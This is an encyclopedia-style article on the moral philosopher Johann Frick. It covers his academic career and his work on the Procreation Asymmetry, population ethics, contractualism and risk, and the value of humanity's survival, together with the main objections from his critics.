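# Johann Frick: Career and Moral Philosophy

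## Who is Johann Frick, and what does he work on?

Johann Frick is a moral philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley. He works mainly on population ethics, which concerns choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be, and on the ethics of imposing risks. In his best-known papers, he asks whether we have any reason to create people just because they would be happy, why it would matter if humanity died out, and when a society may adopt a policy that puts some of its members in danger. He thinks the happiness of possible people gives us no reason to create them. In much of his writing, he tries to show that someone who believes this can still care a great deal about the future.

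### Career

Frick studied for the BPhil, Oxford's graduate degree in philosophy, at Merton College, and was a visiting foreign student (*pensionnaire étranger*) at the École normale supérieure in Paris, according to the American Philosophical Association's *Johann Frick Has Been Awarded the 2017 Kavka/UCI Prize* (2016). He then earned his doctorate at Harvard. His dissertation, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (September 2014), defends the Procreation Asymmetry, the claim that we have strong reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a life just because it would be happy. The title adapts a phrase from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who first discussed the asymmetry in 1967.

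T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm advised Frick's dissertation, and Derek Parfit was the third member of the committee. Scanlon devised contractualism, the theory of right and wrong that Frick later applied to risk. Parfit more or less founded population ethics, Frick's other main subject, with the work he began in the 1970s and his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

Harvard announced in November 2015 that the dissertation had won its Emily and Charles Carrier Prize (*Johann Frick awarded Carrier Prize*, 2015). Frick had moved to Princeton in the spring of 2014, before finishing the doctorate, with a joint appointment in the philosophy department and the University Center for Human Values, Princeton's institute for ethics and political thought. That year he taught a graduate seminar on population ethics and presented the dissertation's first chapter to the Center's faculty seminar. Princeton's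 trustees made him an assistant professor from 1 February 2015 (*Board approves three faculty promotions*, 2015).

By 2019–20 he was also Richard Stockton Bicentennial Preceptor, a named position for junior faculty, according to the University Center for Human Values' *People*. His "Introduction to Moral Philosophy" drew 371 students that year. According to the Center's *Faculty Accomplishments*, no lecture course in the history of Princeton's philosophy department had been larger. It also lists his invited lectures at Harvard, New York University, Berkeley and two other universities. He became an associate professor on 1 July 2020, according to Princeton University's *Board approves faculty promotions* (2020). He resigned effective 1 July 2021 to take a position at Berkeley, according to the university's *Faculty members submit resignations* (2021).

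### The ideas he works with

Most moral questions concern a fixed group of people, as when a doctor has to divide a scarce medicine among patients. Other decisions change who will exist. Having a child is the obvious case, but policies that seem unrelated to births can also have this effect. In a passage that Frick quotes, the philosopher John Broome gives the example of road safety. The people saved by a safer road go on to have descendants, whose total well-being will generally be far greater than that of the people saved. Yet nobody counts the descendants' well-being when deciding whether a crash barrier is worth the money. A large part of population ethics is an attempt to find out whether this omission is an enormous mistake or has a good justification.

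Frick's arguments rely on the idea of a life worth living, meaning a life that is good overall for the person who lives it. Following custom, he often calls such a life "happy" and its opposite "miserable", though neither word refers to mood. He takes no side on what makes a life go well, because he thinks the Procreation Asymmetry is true whichever theory of well-being is right. He uses "not worth living" only for a life with so much uncompensated suffering that permanent unconsciousness would have been better. A life spent entirely in a coma is not worth living in the ordinary sense, but it does not meet this stricter definition.

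He also relies on the notion of a pro tanto reason, a reason that counts in favour of an act but that other reasons can outweigh. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason to go. If a stranger collapses on the way, helping the stranger matters more, but the promise still counts, and the friend is owed an explanation. The distinction between a reason and an obligation matters in debates about procreation. Frick holds that a future child's happiness, taken by itself, is no reason at all to have the child. This is a stronger claim than denying that couples have a duty to have children, a duty few people think exists. Someone could deny the duty and still hold that the child's happiness is a pro tanto reason, usually outweighed by the burdens on the parents.

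His main opponents are totalists. Totalism is the view that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains in total. Give each life a number for its lifetime well-being, with zero marking the point at which a life stops being worth living. For a population of *n* people with levels *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the value of the outcome is then

*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ.

According to totalism, creating a happy person always makes the world better if nobody else is made worse off, because any new life with well-being above zero raises the total. Totalism is a claim about which outcomes are better. Act-utilitarians who accept it also claim that we always have decisive moral reason to do whatever makes the world go best. Together, the two claims imply that we have a reason to create happy people.

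The formula has a consequence that many philosophers find very hard to accept. Suppose one world has 10 billion people at level 100, and another has 2 trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. The totals are 1 trillion and 2 trillion, so the totalist has to prefer the second world. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Frick counts the Asymmetry's help in blocking this conclusion as a theoretical advantage, since the argument for the conclusion needs the extra lives to count in favour of the larger world.

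Scanlon's contractualism starts from what people can justify to one another. An act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on how that person's burden under the principle compares with the burden each other person would bear under the alternatives. Suppose a city could spare a million residents a mild headache by a measure that would cause one resident to lose a leg. If we add up well-being, enough headaches outweigh the leg. A contractualist instead compares the resident's loss with each other person's headache. Losing a leg is far worse, so the city may not go ahead. Philosophers call theories that combine many people's smaller claims "aggregative", and much of contractualism's appeal lies in avoiding that step. Frick's work on risk addresses cases where nobody knows beforehand who will lose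 the leg, which makes the test harder to apply.

### Publications

Frick's reputation rests on a handful of long articles and chapters:

- *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), on when a risky policy is justifiable to each person it affects.
- *What We Owe to Hypocrites* (2016), on whether the force of a justification can depend on who offers it.
- *On the survival of humanity* (2017), on what moral reasons we have to keep humanity going in the long term.
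- *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020), on why we should avoid creating miserable people but need not create happy ones.
- *National Partiality, Immigration, and the Problem of Double-Jeopardy* (2020), on favouring compatriots and restricting immigration.
- *Context-Dependent Betterness and the Mere Addition Paradox* (2022), on Parfit's argument that adding happy lives leads, by steps that each look harmless, to the Repugnant Conclusion.

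Half of the works on this list developed from Frick's dissertation. The 2020 article on the Asymmetry shares its title and most of its abstract with the first chapter. The Mere Addition Paradox is a main topic of the second chapter, and the third ends with an early version of the argument about humanity's survival. Frick has in effect spent more than a decade developing one position, while also writing the papers on contractualism.

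*Contractualism and Social Risk* won the 2017 Gregory Kavka/University of California, Irvine Prize in Political Philosophy, which the American Philosophical Association awards every other year for a single article, chapter or essay. The prize came with $500 and a symposium at the association's 2017 meeting in Seattle, with Frick responding to panellists' comments on the article. The selection committee thought he had shown how contractualists could deal with one of their hardest problems without becoming aggregative, "but only if contractualists become more modest in their ambitions". This condition is significant because it means that Frick is both defending Scanlon's theory and proposing to narrow its scope.

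Frick's article on the Asymmetry has probably received the most attention from other philosophers. A critic who uses it in advanced ethics classes wrote in *Against conditional beneficence* that it is "widely regarded as the best existing defense of the asymmetry", but argued that conceptual errors undermine it. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) devoted a journal article, *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, to criticizing it, though they granted that Frick's account is more plausible than earlier ones.

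The immigration chapter is the outlier. Princeton University's *Johann Frick*, a profile from his time there, lists the ethics of immigration and national partiality among his interests at the time, along with moral luck (whether things outside our control can affect how much blame we deserve) and moral dilemmas. National partiality is the idea that a state may, or even must, give its own citizens' interests more weight than those of foreigners.

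The idea matters in the immigration debate because it offers a quick defence of border controls. Freiman and Hidalgo (2016), in *National Partiality and the Rights of Foreigners*, imagine an American official who concedes that immigration restrictions limit foreigners' freedom but replies that the US government only has to protect its citizens' liberties. They reject the defence, partly because they think the restrictions interfere with more than foreigners' freedom. Even someone who finds partiality reasonable in general can worry about this use of it, because the state that favours its citizens also decides who may become one. The worry is natural for a contractualist, since the person turned away at the border also seems entitled to a justification.

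### Recent talks

Frick also spoke about how philosophers should argue in public at a Princeton conference in honour of Peter Singer, his former colleague at the Center for Human Values. Singer is a utilitarian philosopher known for *Animal Liberation* and his arguments about global poverty. The conference was most likely the farewell conference of 13 and 14 May 2024 that Princeton University announced in *Peter Singer Princeton Farewell Conference* (2024).

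Leiter Reports' *Frick on Singer* excerpts the remarks, in which Frick observed that Singer, though an avowed utilitarian for most of his career, rarely argues that a conclusion is true because utilitarianism entails it. Singer appeals far more often to "mid-level principles", which people with very different moral outlooks can accept, and Frick took this to be a major reason for his success as a public intellectual. Singer's most famous argument, for example, starts from the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, we ought to do so. A Kantian or a Christian can accept that principle as readily as a utilitarian can.

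Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, agreed with the observation but thought it was an incomplete explanation, and suggested that Singer's moral message had also suited a neoliberal era. He was also interested in what Frick had to say about Singer's "esotericism". In utilitarian writing, the word usually means the view that it can be right to do or privately recommend something that it would be wrong to advocate openly. A philosopher who holds one theory but argues publicly from other premises invites questions about whether he takes this view, even if he believes those premises too.

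Frick was due to return to population ethics in a more recent talk, *The Value of Life, the Value of Virtue*, at the University of Wisconsin on 24 April 2026. His abstract begins with the saying that population ethics is "the graveyard of moral theories", because views that look promising for a fixed set of people so often fail once new people are considered. Frick wanted to ask instead what the field can "give back" to moral philosophy. He planned to solve the puzzle of the Procreation Asymmetry first, then apply the solution to other problems about the value of showing certain virtues and of fulfilling our desires.

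The abstract doesn't state the parallels, but they might go like this. Someone who wants to learn the piano has a reason to take lessons, but it would be strange to think that people also have a reason to acquire new desires just to satisfy them. Courage in danger is admirable, but nobody should start a fire in order to be brave in it. In each case, something is worth doing well if the occasion arises, and that gives us no reason to create the occasion. If creating happy people is like these examples, the Asymmetry is much less odd than its critics suppose. A totalist can answer that a happy life is good in a way that a satisfied craving for piano lessons is not, and that the comparison therefore assumes what Frick has to prove.

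## Why avoid creating miserable people but not seek to create happy ones?

A couple might know that any child they conceive will suffer so badly, from birth to an early death, that its life will not be worth living. Nearly everyone thinks such a couple have a strong moral reason not to conceive. If the child would instead flourish, many people think the couple may choose either way and have no moral reason to have the child. These two judgements make up the Procreation Asymmetry. Both concern only the future person's own happiness or misery, not effects on others, such as the grandparents' joy.

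Frick does not claim to have a decisive argument against totalists, who think we do have reason to create happy people. He wants to explain the Asymmetry without assuming it, so he has to answer two challenges. The first is to explain why we have reason to benefit existing people, for instance by saving their lives, but not to benefit possible people by giving them a life. The second is to explain why the fact that a life would be bad for someone counts against creating it, if the fact that a life would be good for someone doesn't count in favour. The general claim that harms matter more than benefits doesn't answer these challenges, because making an existing person miserable seems about as bad as creating a miserable person, and whether the person already exists seems to matter only for happiness.

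### The Non-Identity Problem

An explanation of the Asymmetry must also address Derek Parfit's Non-Identity Problem. A woman has decided to have a child. If she conceives now, the child will be moderately happy. If she waits, she will have a different child, who will be very happy, and waiting would not make her worse off. Almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to wait. Yet conceiving now would not be bad for the child she would have, whose life would be worth living and who would otherwise never exist.

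Frick shows that the main theories get either the Asymmetry or this case wrong:

| Theory | Whose well-being gives us reasons | Reason against a miserable life? | No reason for a happy life? | Reason to wait for the happier child? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Everyone who could exist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Presentism | People who exist now | No | Yes | No |
| Actualism | People who ever exist, given what we do | Yes | Yes | No |
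| Asymmetrical necessitarianism | Everyone, if the well-being is negative; if it is positive, only people who will exist whatever we do | Yes | Yes | No |

Another defect of actualism is that it can make every option wrong, even when one is plainly less bad. Suppose we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. If we create J, only J's suffering counts, so we should have created K. If we create K, we should have created J, by the same reasoning.

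Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes the same difficulty for theories on which morality is about avoiding reasonable complaints. People who never exist have no complaints, which fits the Asymmetry. But the moderately happy child has no complaint either, so these theories give the woman no reason to wait.

Totalism's rivals restrict whose well-being counts, but Frick thinks they keep totalism's mistake of treating well-being as something to promote, whether by making existing people happier or by adding happy people. He finds this approach absurd for other values. We should treat one another justly, but nobody thinks we should have more children so that more people will treat one another justly.

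### Do people who never exist matter?

In place of promotion, Frick proposes that well-being matters because people matter. His argument that happiness is no reason to create someone then goes like this, for any possible person S:

1. It matters whether S is happy only if, and because, S matters.
2. S matters because S has moral status, which depends on S's properties. Frick's own candidates are having a good and being able to have reasons and choose ends, but the argument works with others.
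3. If S never exists, S has no properties.
4. So if S never exists, S's lack of happiness is not a moral concern.
5. If S's potential happiness were a reason to create S, failing to create S would be a moral concern. So it is no such reason.

In his dissertation, Frick called our reasons to benefit people "bearer-dependent", meaning that they are conditional on the person's existence. In the 2020 article, he calls them "bearer-regarding". He also adds a clarification there, which is needed because the same argument seems to remove the reason against creating miserable people. If a person never exists, their escape from misery is no more a moral concern than their lost happiness. Frick responds that we can have a reason in one possible world against bringing about another. A couple who stay childless have a reason against the world with the miserable child, because the child exists and suffers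 in that world.

Bykvist and Campbell ask why, if the couple can have a reason against a world because S would be miserable in it, they can't have a reason in favour of a world because S would be happy in it. S exists in that world too, with all the properties that confer moral status. Frick can't reply that S must actually exist, because that would be actualism. Bykvist and Campbell conclude that he explains the Asymmetry only by relying on another, unexplained asymmetry. The critic who teaches Frick's article in ethics classes similarly complains that Frick asks what there would be to lament in each world, but never what there would be to welcome.

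Frick's best reply is probably to appeal to step 5. If the couple have the miserable child despite their reason not to, there is someone for whose sake they should regret it, whereas if they don't have the happy child, there is no such person. This is a real difference, but a totalist will reject step 5 because they think a missed good can be a moral concern even when nobody misses out on it. The reply also brings Frick close to the complaint-based theories, which cannot explain why the woman should wait. The objection is the most damaging one he faces, because the rest of his account relies on this argument to rule out a reason to create happy people.

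The critic from the ethics classes also accuses Frick of conflating two questions when he attacks the idea of promoting well-being. One is whether we have reason to bring good things into existence. The other is whether people matter only as containers for well-being, so that one person can replace another without loss. A utilitarian can deny that people are containers, value each person's well-being separately for that person's sake, and still want there to be more happy people. The criticism is fair, and it makes Frick's starting point much less appealing. But it doesn't refute the five steps, since Frick can say that even a reason to benefit S for S's own sake depends on S's existence. Bykvist and Campbell ask whether he is entitled to say that.

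### Promises and oxygen masks

The Asymmetry looks less strange if other parts of morality have the same structure, and Frick's main example is the making of promises. Someone who knows she will be unable to walk her neighbour's dog tomorrow has a reason not to promise to do it. But being able to walk the dog would not by itself give her a reason to promise. Once she has promised, she has a reason to turn up. The reason to keep a promise is conditional, because it applies only if there is a promise to keep.

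He generalises this with the notion of a "normative standard", a test for outcomes. Each standard has a ground, which gives it its force, and it applies only to outcomes in which that ground exists. A promise, for example, creates a standard whose ground is the other person's right to have it kept. We have a reason to avoid any outcome that would fail a standard that applies to it. If the outcome would pass, we have no reason of this kind to avoid it, but we also have no reason to prefer it to an outcome where the standard doesn't apply.

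The same pattern appears in matters of prudence. A climber on Mount Everest needs a working oxygen mask, but someone who stays in the lowlands does not. Lacking a mask is a good reason not to attempt the climb, but owning one is no reason to go. Frick thinks that creating a person likewise introduces a new standard, that person's well-being, which a miserable life fails, a happy life meets, and which does not apply if the couple have no child.

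Frick admits that the notion of a standard is lopsided, and that it would beg the question to use it without first arguing that we have no reason to create happy people. The examples could still make his view more believable, though Aaron (2022) doubts this in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*. If you are already going to bring a friend cookies this afternoon, promising to do so usually makes the afternoon no better. Kept promises add nothing good in such cases and broken ones are bad, so even someone who wants to promote the good has no reason to go around making promises. A happy life, by contrast, is good for the person who lives it. Aaron argues that the parallel with justice fails too, for example if just dealings have no value beyond what they contribute to people's lives.

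Frick could answer that a happy life, though good for its owner, adds nothing to the overall good. As Aaron points out, he would still need to explain why a miserable life makes things worse overall. The objection succeeds against using promising as evidence for the Asymmetry, but it doesn't show that the Asymmetry is false. Frick can still use promising to illustrate what a conditional reason is.

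There may be better parallels. In *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, Li describes Mary, who is considering trying a drug that will give her an intense craving for it every morning. She has a reason not to start if she won't be able to get more, but a free lifetime supply gives her no reason to start. Li finds the same pattern with beliefs: we have a reason not to acquire a belief because it is false, but no reason to acquire a trivial one just because it is true. This strengthens the case for the Asymmetry but weakens Frick's explanation of it, because beliefs and cravings have no rights or dignity. Frick might reply that his standards already cover more than people's moral status, as the Everest example shows, but he would still need to explain why all these standards have the same asymmetry.

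### The Threshold Requirement

Frick next restates the standard for procreation as a conditional reason. Such a reason can take two forms:

- **Narrow scope:** If I create a person, then I have a reason to ensure that the person's life is worth living.
- **Wide scope:** I have a reason to ensure that (if I create a person, the person's life is worth living).

In the narrow form, the reason arises only if I create someone. Frick rejects this form because it cannot explain why a couple should avoid conceiving a child with an incurable and agonising disease. Before they conceive, they have no reason that concerns the child's welfare, and afterwards they have a reason to do something impossible. In the wide form, which Frick calls the Threshold Requirement, the couple have a reason from the start to avoid creating a child whose life is not worth living, and they can always do so by not having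 the child.

Frick still has to get from this conditional reason to a plain reason not to conceive, and logicians usually forbid such steps. It is necessarily true that if there is water in the glass, there is something in the glass. There is water in the glass, but it doesn't follow that there is necessarily something in it. Frick therefore adopts two limited rules, following the philosopher Patricia Greenspan. Both start from a reason to ensure that (if *p*, then *q*):

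- **Rule 1:** If I can no longer prevent *p*, I have a reason to bring about *q*.
- **Rule 2:** If I cannot bring about *q*, I have a reason not to bring about *p*.

Let *p* be "I create this child" and *q* be "this child's life is worth living". If the child's life would be irredeemably miserable, *q* cannot be made true, so Rule 2 gives a reason not to create the child. If the child would be happy, neither rule gives a reason to create them. Once the child exists, Rule 1 gives a reason to make their life worth living.

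Bykvist and Campbell's smallest objection is that the Threshold Requirement counts against creating someone whose life would be exactly neutral, which Frick can fix by lowering the threshold slightly. Their more serious objection is that even if the requirement gives us no reason to create happy people, we might have a reason from another source. The duty to keep promises gives us no reason to feed the hungry, but we still have one. Frick's claim that the Threshold Requirement alone yields both parts of the Asymmetry is therefore too strong, and he has to rely on the five steps about people who never exist.

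They also notice that a couple who have a happy child make the conditional true, and so do something they have a strong reason to do. A couple who stay childless make it true as well, so both choices comply with a strong reason. But the intuition was that the child's happiness gives no reason to procreate. Bykvist and Campbell suggest that the reason should apply only when one of the options would make the conditional false. That solves this problem, but it doesn't show that there is no other reason to create happy people.

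Frick's principle gives us a reason to make it true that "if I create a person, the person is happy." Aaron asks why there shouldn't be a mirror-image principle, a reason to make it false that "if I create a person, the person is not happy." The only way to make that second conditional false is to create a happy person, so with both principles in place, the Asymmetry disappears. Frick could say that the mirror principle is absurd for promises, since it would have us make promises in order to keep them. But if kept promises add nothing good, we can infer little about happy lives from that absurdity.

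### A child at 5, a child at 9, or no child

Nothing so far explains why the woman should wait for the happier child. She might have three options: Ana, whose life would be at level 5; Ben, a different child, whose life would be at level 9; or no child. Lives above zero are worth living, so Ana and Ben both pass the Threshold Requirement. Frick adds the Selection Requirement, under which she has a reason to create the person with higher well-being if she is going to create someone. A parallel rule, the Maximization Requirement, covers cases in which the same child could have a life at 5 or at 9.

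These reasons are contrastive. They are reasons to do one thing rather than another, and they may disappear when the alternative changes:

| Her options | Totalism | Frick |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (5) or no child | Reason to create Ana | No reason to create Ana |
| Ben (9) or no child | Reason to create Ben | No reason to create Ben |
| Ana (5) or Ben (9) | Stronger reason to create Ben | Reason to create Ben rather than Ana |

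If a doctor can give one existing patient a benefit of 5 or another a benefit of 9, she should choose the larger benefit. She would also have a reason to help the first patient if that patient were the only one she could help. The woman, by contrast, has no such reason to create Ana when Ana is the only child she could have.

The 2020 version of the Selection Requirement compares how well each child would satisfy their own standard, whereas the dissertation compares their levels of well-being directly. The dissertation's wording is safer. Suppose Ana's well-being could never exceed 5, while Ben's could have reached 12. The critic from the ethics classes points out that Ana might then satisfy her own standard perfectly while Ben did not, in which case the 2020 version would imply that the woman should create Ana. To avoid this, Frick has to measure everyone on a common scale.

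Frick defends the Selection Requirement by arguing that if we create someone, we have reason to want that person's life to go as well as possible in absolute terms. Ben's life would be closer to this ideal than Ana's. Bykvist and Campbell object that if lives can always get better, as he believes, there is no ideal level to be close to. That problem looks manageable, since a life at level 9 is closer than a life at level 5 to any level above 9.

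Their other objection is harder to meet. Suppose the ideal is 10. The woman would then have 5 units of regret for Ana's sake, 1 for Ben's, and none if she had no child. If she should minimise regret, she should stay childless, and so should anyone whose child would fall short of the ideal. If we count reasons to be glad instead, she would have 5 for Ana, 9 for Ben and none for no child, which gives her a reason to create Ben. Frick can insist that she should compare only the outcomes in which she has a child, but that is the result he set out to justify. This is the most damaging objection after the problem with the five steps, because explaining both puzzles together was supposed to be his advantage over earlier theories.

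Aaron thinks the Selection Requirement lacks support outside procreation as well. In the 2020 article, Frick gives the example of choosing between two workers, both adequately paid, one of whom would keep more of the wage after tax. He thinks we have a reason to hire that worker even if the total good done is the same. In Aaron's version, one freelance designer would take home $4,000 and the other $5,000, but both want the same computer, which costs $2,000 in the first designer's country and $3,000 in the second's. Other prices are the same, so each would have $2,000 left after buying it. People Aaron has asked tend to think it doesn't matter whom you hire. Frick could deny that the higher wage is any more adequate, but then his example would no longer support the requirement.

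The rival theory in Aaron's 2023 article starts from the claim that we have reason to prevent what is bad for people but no reason to promote what is good for them. Unfulfilled potential, judged by how well human lives can go, counts as a misfortune. Someone who dies at 30 after a good life suffers more of this misfortune than someone who dies at 70, so we should create the person who would live longer. The theory is simpler than Frick's, but it faces a similar worry about regret. If every life leaves some potential unfulfilled, having no child would prevent that misfortune too.

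### The Mere Addition Paradox

The example of Ana and Ben also raises a problem for claims about which outcomes are better. In the dissertation's second chapter, Frick holds that creating a happy person does not make the world better, but that Ben's existence would be better than Ana's. If we rank the outcomes on a single scale, having no child must be at least as good as having Ben, and so better than having Ana. But we can imagine a third, happier child at 12, and by the same reasoning having no child is then better than having Ben. Repeating the argument with ever happier children implies that having no child is better than creating any happy person. Frick avoids this conclusion by holding that how two outcomes compare can depend on which other options are available, as well as on what the outcomes contain, because he ties betterness to our reasons for choosing.

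He uses the same idea against Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. The paradox starts with a million people at level 100. Adding another million at level 20, without affecting anyone else, seems to make the world no worse. Bringing everyone to level 70 then raises both the total and the average, and seems to make the world better. The result therefore seems no worse than the original population, and repeating the steps leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Frick replies that a comparison that holds between two of these populations may fail when the third is also available, so we cannot simply combine the comparisons. A drawback of this reply is that an option nobody takes can change which of two others is better.

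## Why should humanity survive, if extra happy lives do not make the world better?

If a possible person's happiness is no reason to create them, it may seem not to matter whether people go on having children. Some philosophers have used this implication against the Procreation Asymmetry. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick agrees that we have moral reason to keep humanity going, and tries to explain why without giving up the Asymmetry.

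The puzzle is about extinction itself, not the deaths that a nuclear war or a plague would cause. Humanity might also die out because people gradually became infertile, with the last generation living long, comfortable lives. Many people think that even this would be terrible.

### Self-interest and the "afterlife"

People alive today have selfish reasons to want successors. Without younger people, the last generation would have nobody to grow its food or nurse it in old age. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a deeper version of this thought in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where the "afterlife" is the survival of other people after our own deaths. He asks us to imagine learning that we will live a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die. A cancer researcher would probably see little point in carrying on, and many other activities would seem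 hollow too. Scheffler concludes that much of what we value in our own lives depends on people who do not exist yet.

Frick does not think such reasons are enough. They explain why humanity should outlast us, but not why it should last for a very long time. Cancer research is still worthwhile if humanity lasts only a few more centuries, and hardly anyone would despair on hearing that humanity will die out in a hundred thousand years. It also seems odd to say that humanity should survive mainly to make our own projects worthwhile.

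### The Argument from Additional Lives

Totalists can easily explain why the distant future matters. They think we have reason to maximize the number of happy lives ever lived, other things being equal, and the longer humanity lasts, the more such lives there will be. Frick calls this the Argument from Additional Lives. It implies that we have an enormous reason to ensure humanity's survival, since another million years would contain 125 trillion lives if 10 billion people were alive at any time and each lived for 80 years.

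Frick rejects the first premise, that we have reason to maximize the number of happy lives. He also thinks the argument is wrong about what we care about. Suppose 10 trillion equally happy people could live either in a thousand generations of 10 billion or in ten generations of a trillion, after which humanity would die out. If only the number of happy lives mattered, we should be indifferent. Most people who worry about extinction would much prefer the longer history. A totalist can reply that the longer history would probably contain more discoveries or better music, but then something besides the number of happy lives matters.

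### Is adding a happy person neutral?

The totalist premise conflicts with the Intuition of Neutrality, the thought that adding a person with a life worth living does not in itself make the world better or worse. This can't mean that the worlds with and without the extra person are equally good. If it did, a world where that person has a wellbeing level of 5 and a world where they have a level of 6 would each be exactly as good as the world without them, and therefore as good as each other. But the second is better, because it is better for that person and worse for nobody.

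Defenders of neutrality therefore say that the larger and smaller populations are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good either. Careers are often incommensurate too. Someone may find that being a musician is neither better nor worse than being a lawyer, and a slightly higher salary for the lawyer might not make law the better choice. If the two careers were exactly equally good, any raise would make it better.

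John Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". Frick discusses the objection using four outcomes, in which the numbers are lifetime well-being and a dash means that the person never exists:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | – |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

B only adds a happy person to A, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because it contains the same people with more well-being in total, more equally shared. So C is not worse than A, since if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. Yet person 3 is worse off in C than in A, and the only other change is the addition of person 4, which was supposed to be neutral. We would expect a bad change and a neutral one to be bad overall, but adding person 4 seems to cancel person 3's loss.

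Frick replies that neutrality has to be greedy. Suppose it weren't, so that when someone new was added, changes for existing people always determined which outcome was better. D would then be better than A, because person 2 gains 2 and person 3 loses only 1. A would be better than C, because person 3 loses 1 in C and nobody else who exists in A gains. So D would be better than C. But C and D are equally good from an impartial point of view, because both contain one person at 2, one at 3 and two at 4, and they differ only in who has which life.

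Frick therefore rejects what he calls the decomposition principle, the assumption that a bad change and a neutral change must together make things worse. The career example makes this easier to accept. If careers in law and music are incommensurate, law with a small pay cut may still not be worse than music, even though the pay cut is bad.

Broome can accept all of this and conclude that we should give up neutrality. Mogensen (2023) explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Broome also thinks greediness defeats the purpose of the intuition. We wanted to ignore changes in population size when we make decisions, but we can't ignore them if they cancel other people's gains and losses.

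This greedy neutrality can also offset very large losses. Adding a thousand people at level 1 to a world with one person at level 100 is neutral. Moving all 1,001 people to level 1.2 then raises the total from 1,100 to about 1,201 and makes everyone equal. By the same reasoning, the result is no worse than the single life at 100, although the first person has lost nearly everything, a loss for which a small pay cut is a poor analogy.

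Frick has since changed his view. In his chapter for *Ethics and Existence*, a 2022 collection on Parfit's legacy, he avoids greediness by holding that whether one outcome is better than another depends on the available options, an idea he also uses against the Mere Addition Paradox. Mogensen illustrates the change with three outcomes: Afryea exists alone at welfare level 5, Afryea is at 5 and Beom-seok is at 1, or both are at 4. Frick's earlier reasoning implied that the third outcome is not worse than the first. He now thinks it is worse when those are the only two options, because everyone in it is worse off than Afryea would be alone. The second outcome can no longer be used to show otherwise, because choosing it when both people could have been at 4 would be unjust to Beom-seok, and Frick thinks such injustice makes an outcome worse.

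Mogensen objects that these outcomes might come about without anyone choosing them. There would then be no injustice, and the original reasoning would hold. It would be strange if the presence of a choice affected whether two people at 4 are worse than one at 5. This seems to replace one problem for neutrality with another, since Frick can avoid greediness only if facts about choice affect how good a population is.

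### The Argument from the Final Value of Humanity

Defending neutrality removes a totalist reason for survival without putting anything in its place. Frick's replacement is the Argument from the Final Value of Humanity:

1. Humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not for what it is useful for.
2. Responding properly to something's final value includes being disposed to preserve it.
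3. So we have a pro tanto reason to ensure that humanity survives.

Many people already believe that it would be sad if a species, a language or a culture disappeared, even if nobody needed it. Frick thinks humanity deserves at least this response because of its unique capacities, such as rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to make and appreciate art.

Frick draws on Scheffler and the political philosopher G. A. Cohen for the second premise. Scheffler argued that it makes little sense to value things while seeing no reason to preserve any of them. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. Someone who would happily swap a medieval cathedral for a slightly finer building values only the beauty the cathedral supplies, not the cathedral itself.

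This explains why we might want humanity to last longer without wanting it to be larger. A conservationist wants enough tigers for the species to survive, but has no reason to want as many as possible. Frick holds that we can cherish, protect or savour something without wanting more instances of it. The argument is also consistent with the Asymmetry. It gives us a reason to create some people, but the reason is that humanity cannot continue without them, not that they would be happy.

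James Lenman had already challenged this way of thinking in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002). The world may be better for containing white rhinos and jazz, but it isn't obviously better still if they last longer. Nobody regrets that the Romans had no jazz. Lenman also asks why it should matter whether humanity dies out later, since it will die out eventually.

Frick's account of valuing offers an answer. The objection works against someone who wants to spread good things over as much of history as possible, but preserving something is a response to a thing that already exists. The Romans can't be faulted for not cherishing jazz, which didn't exist yet, but someone who could easily save the last white rhinos and doesn't bother has failed to respond to their value. It also isn't pointless to save a thing now because it must end some day, just as it isn't pointless to save a friend who will eventually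 die.

Jazz is the harder case, because an art form can go on for too long. Mogensen similarly suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's film-making career might have been greater if he had retired in 1980. If humanity's value lay in the average quality of its achievements, a long and mediocre future could count against survival. Frick can reply that the value lies in our capacities, which later generations would still have even if they never produced another Bach.

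### What would have to survive?

Frick leaves open what counts as the survival of humanity. He imagines people living like mayflies, in separate generations that each start from scratch, knowing nothing of those before them. The species would survive, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be gone. He also does not settle whether "posthumans", descendants very different from us, would count.

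Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that this gap is a problem for the argument. When Frick says that we can value something without wanting more instances of it, the thing valued might be human beings or humanity. If he means human beings, we could honour their value while having no children, and so let humanity die out. Frick confirmed to her that he does not intend this conclusion. If he means humanity as something beyond its members, he needs to explain how we could prolong it without creating more people.

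Her own comparison with a forest seems to solve most of the problem. Someone who wants to preserve a forest has to plant new trees as old ones die, but need not plant a second forest or enlarge the first. Frick can likewise say that humanity as a whole has final value and that we need new people to maintain it. He does not have to show that humanity could continue without them.

It is harder to say which features humanity must keep. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, so that the species survives without the capacities that Frick says make it valuable. In another of her cases, everyone has a wretched life. Frick writes that humanity's value gives us reason to keep it flourishing, not just to see that it "grimly soldiers on". Finneron-Burns asks whether humanity would have ended in this case or would continue without its value. The answer matters little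 for what we should do, since Frick's reason to prevent extinction would be gone or much weaker either way.

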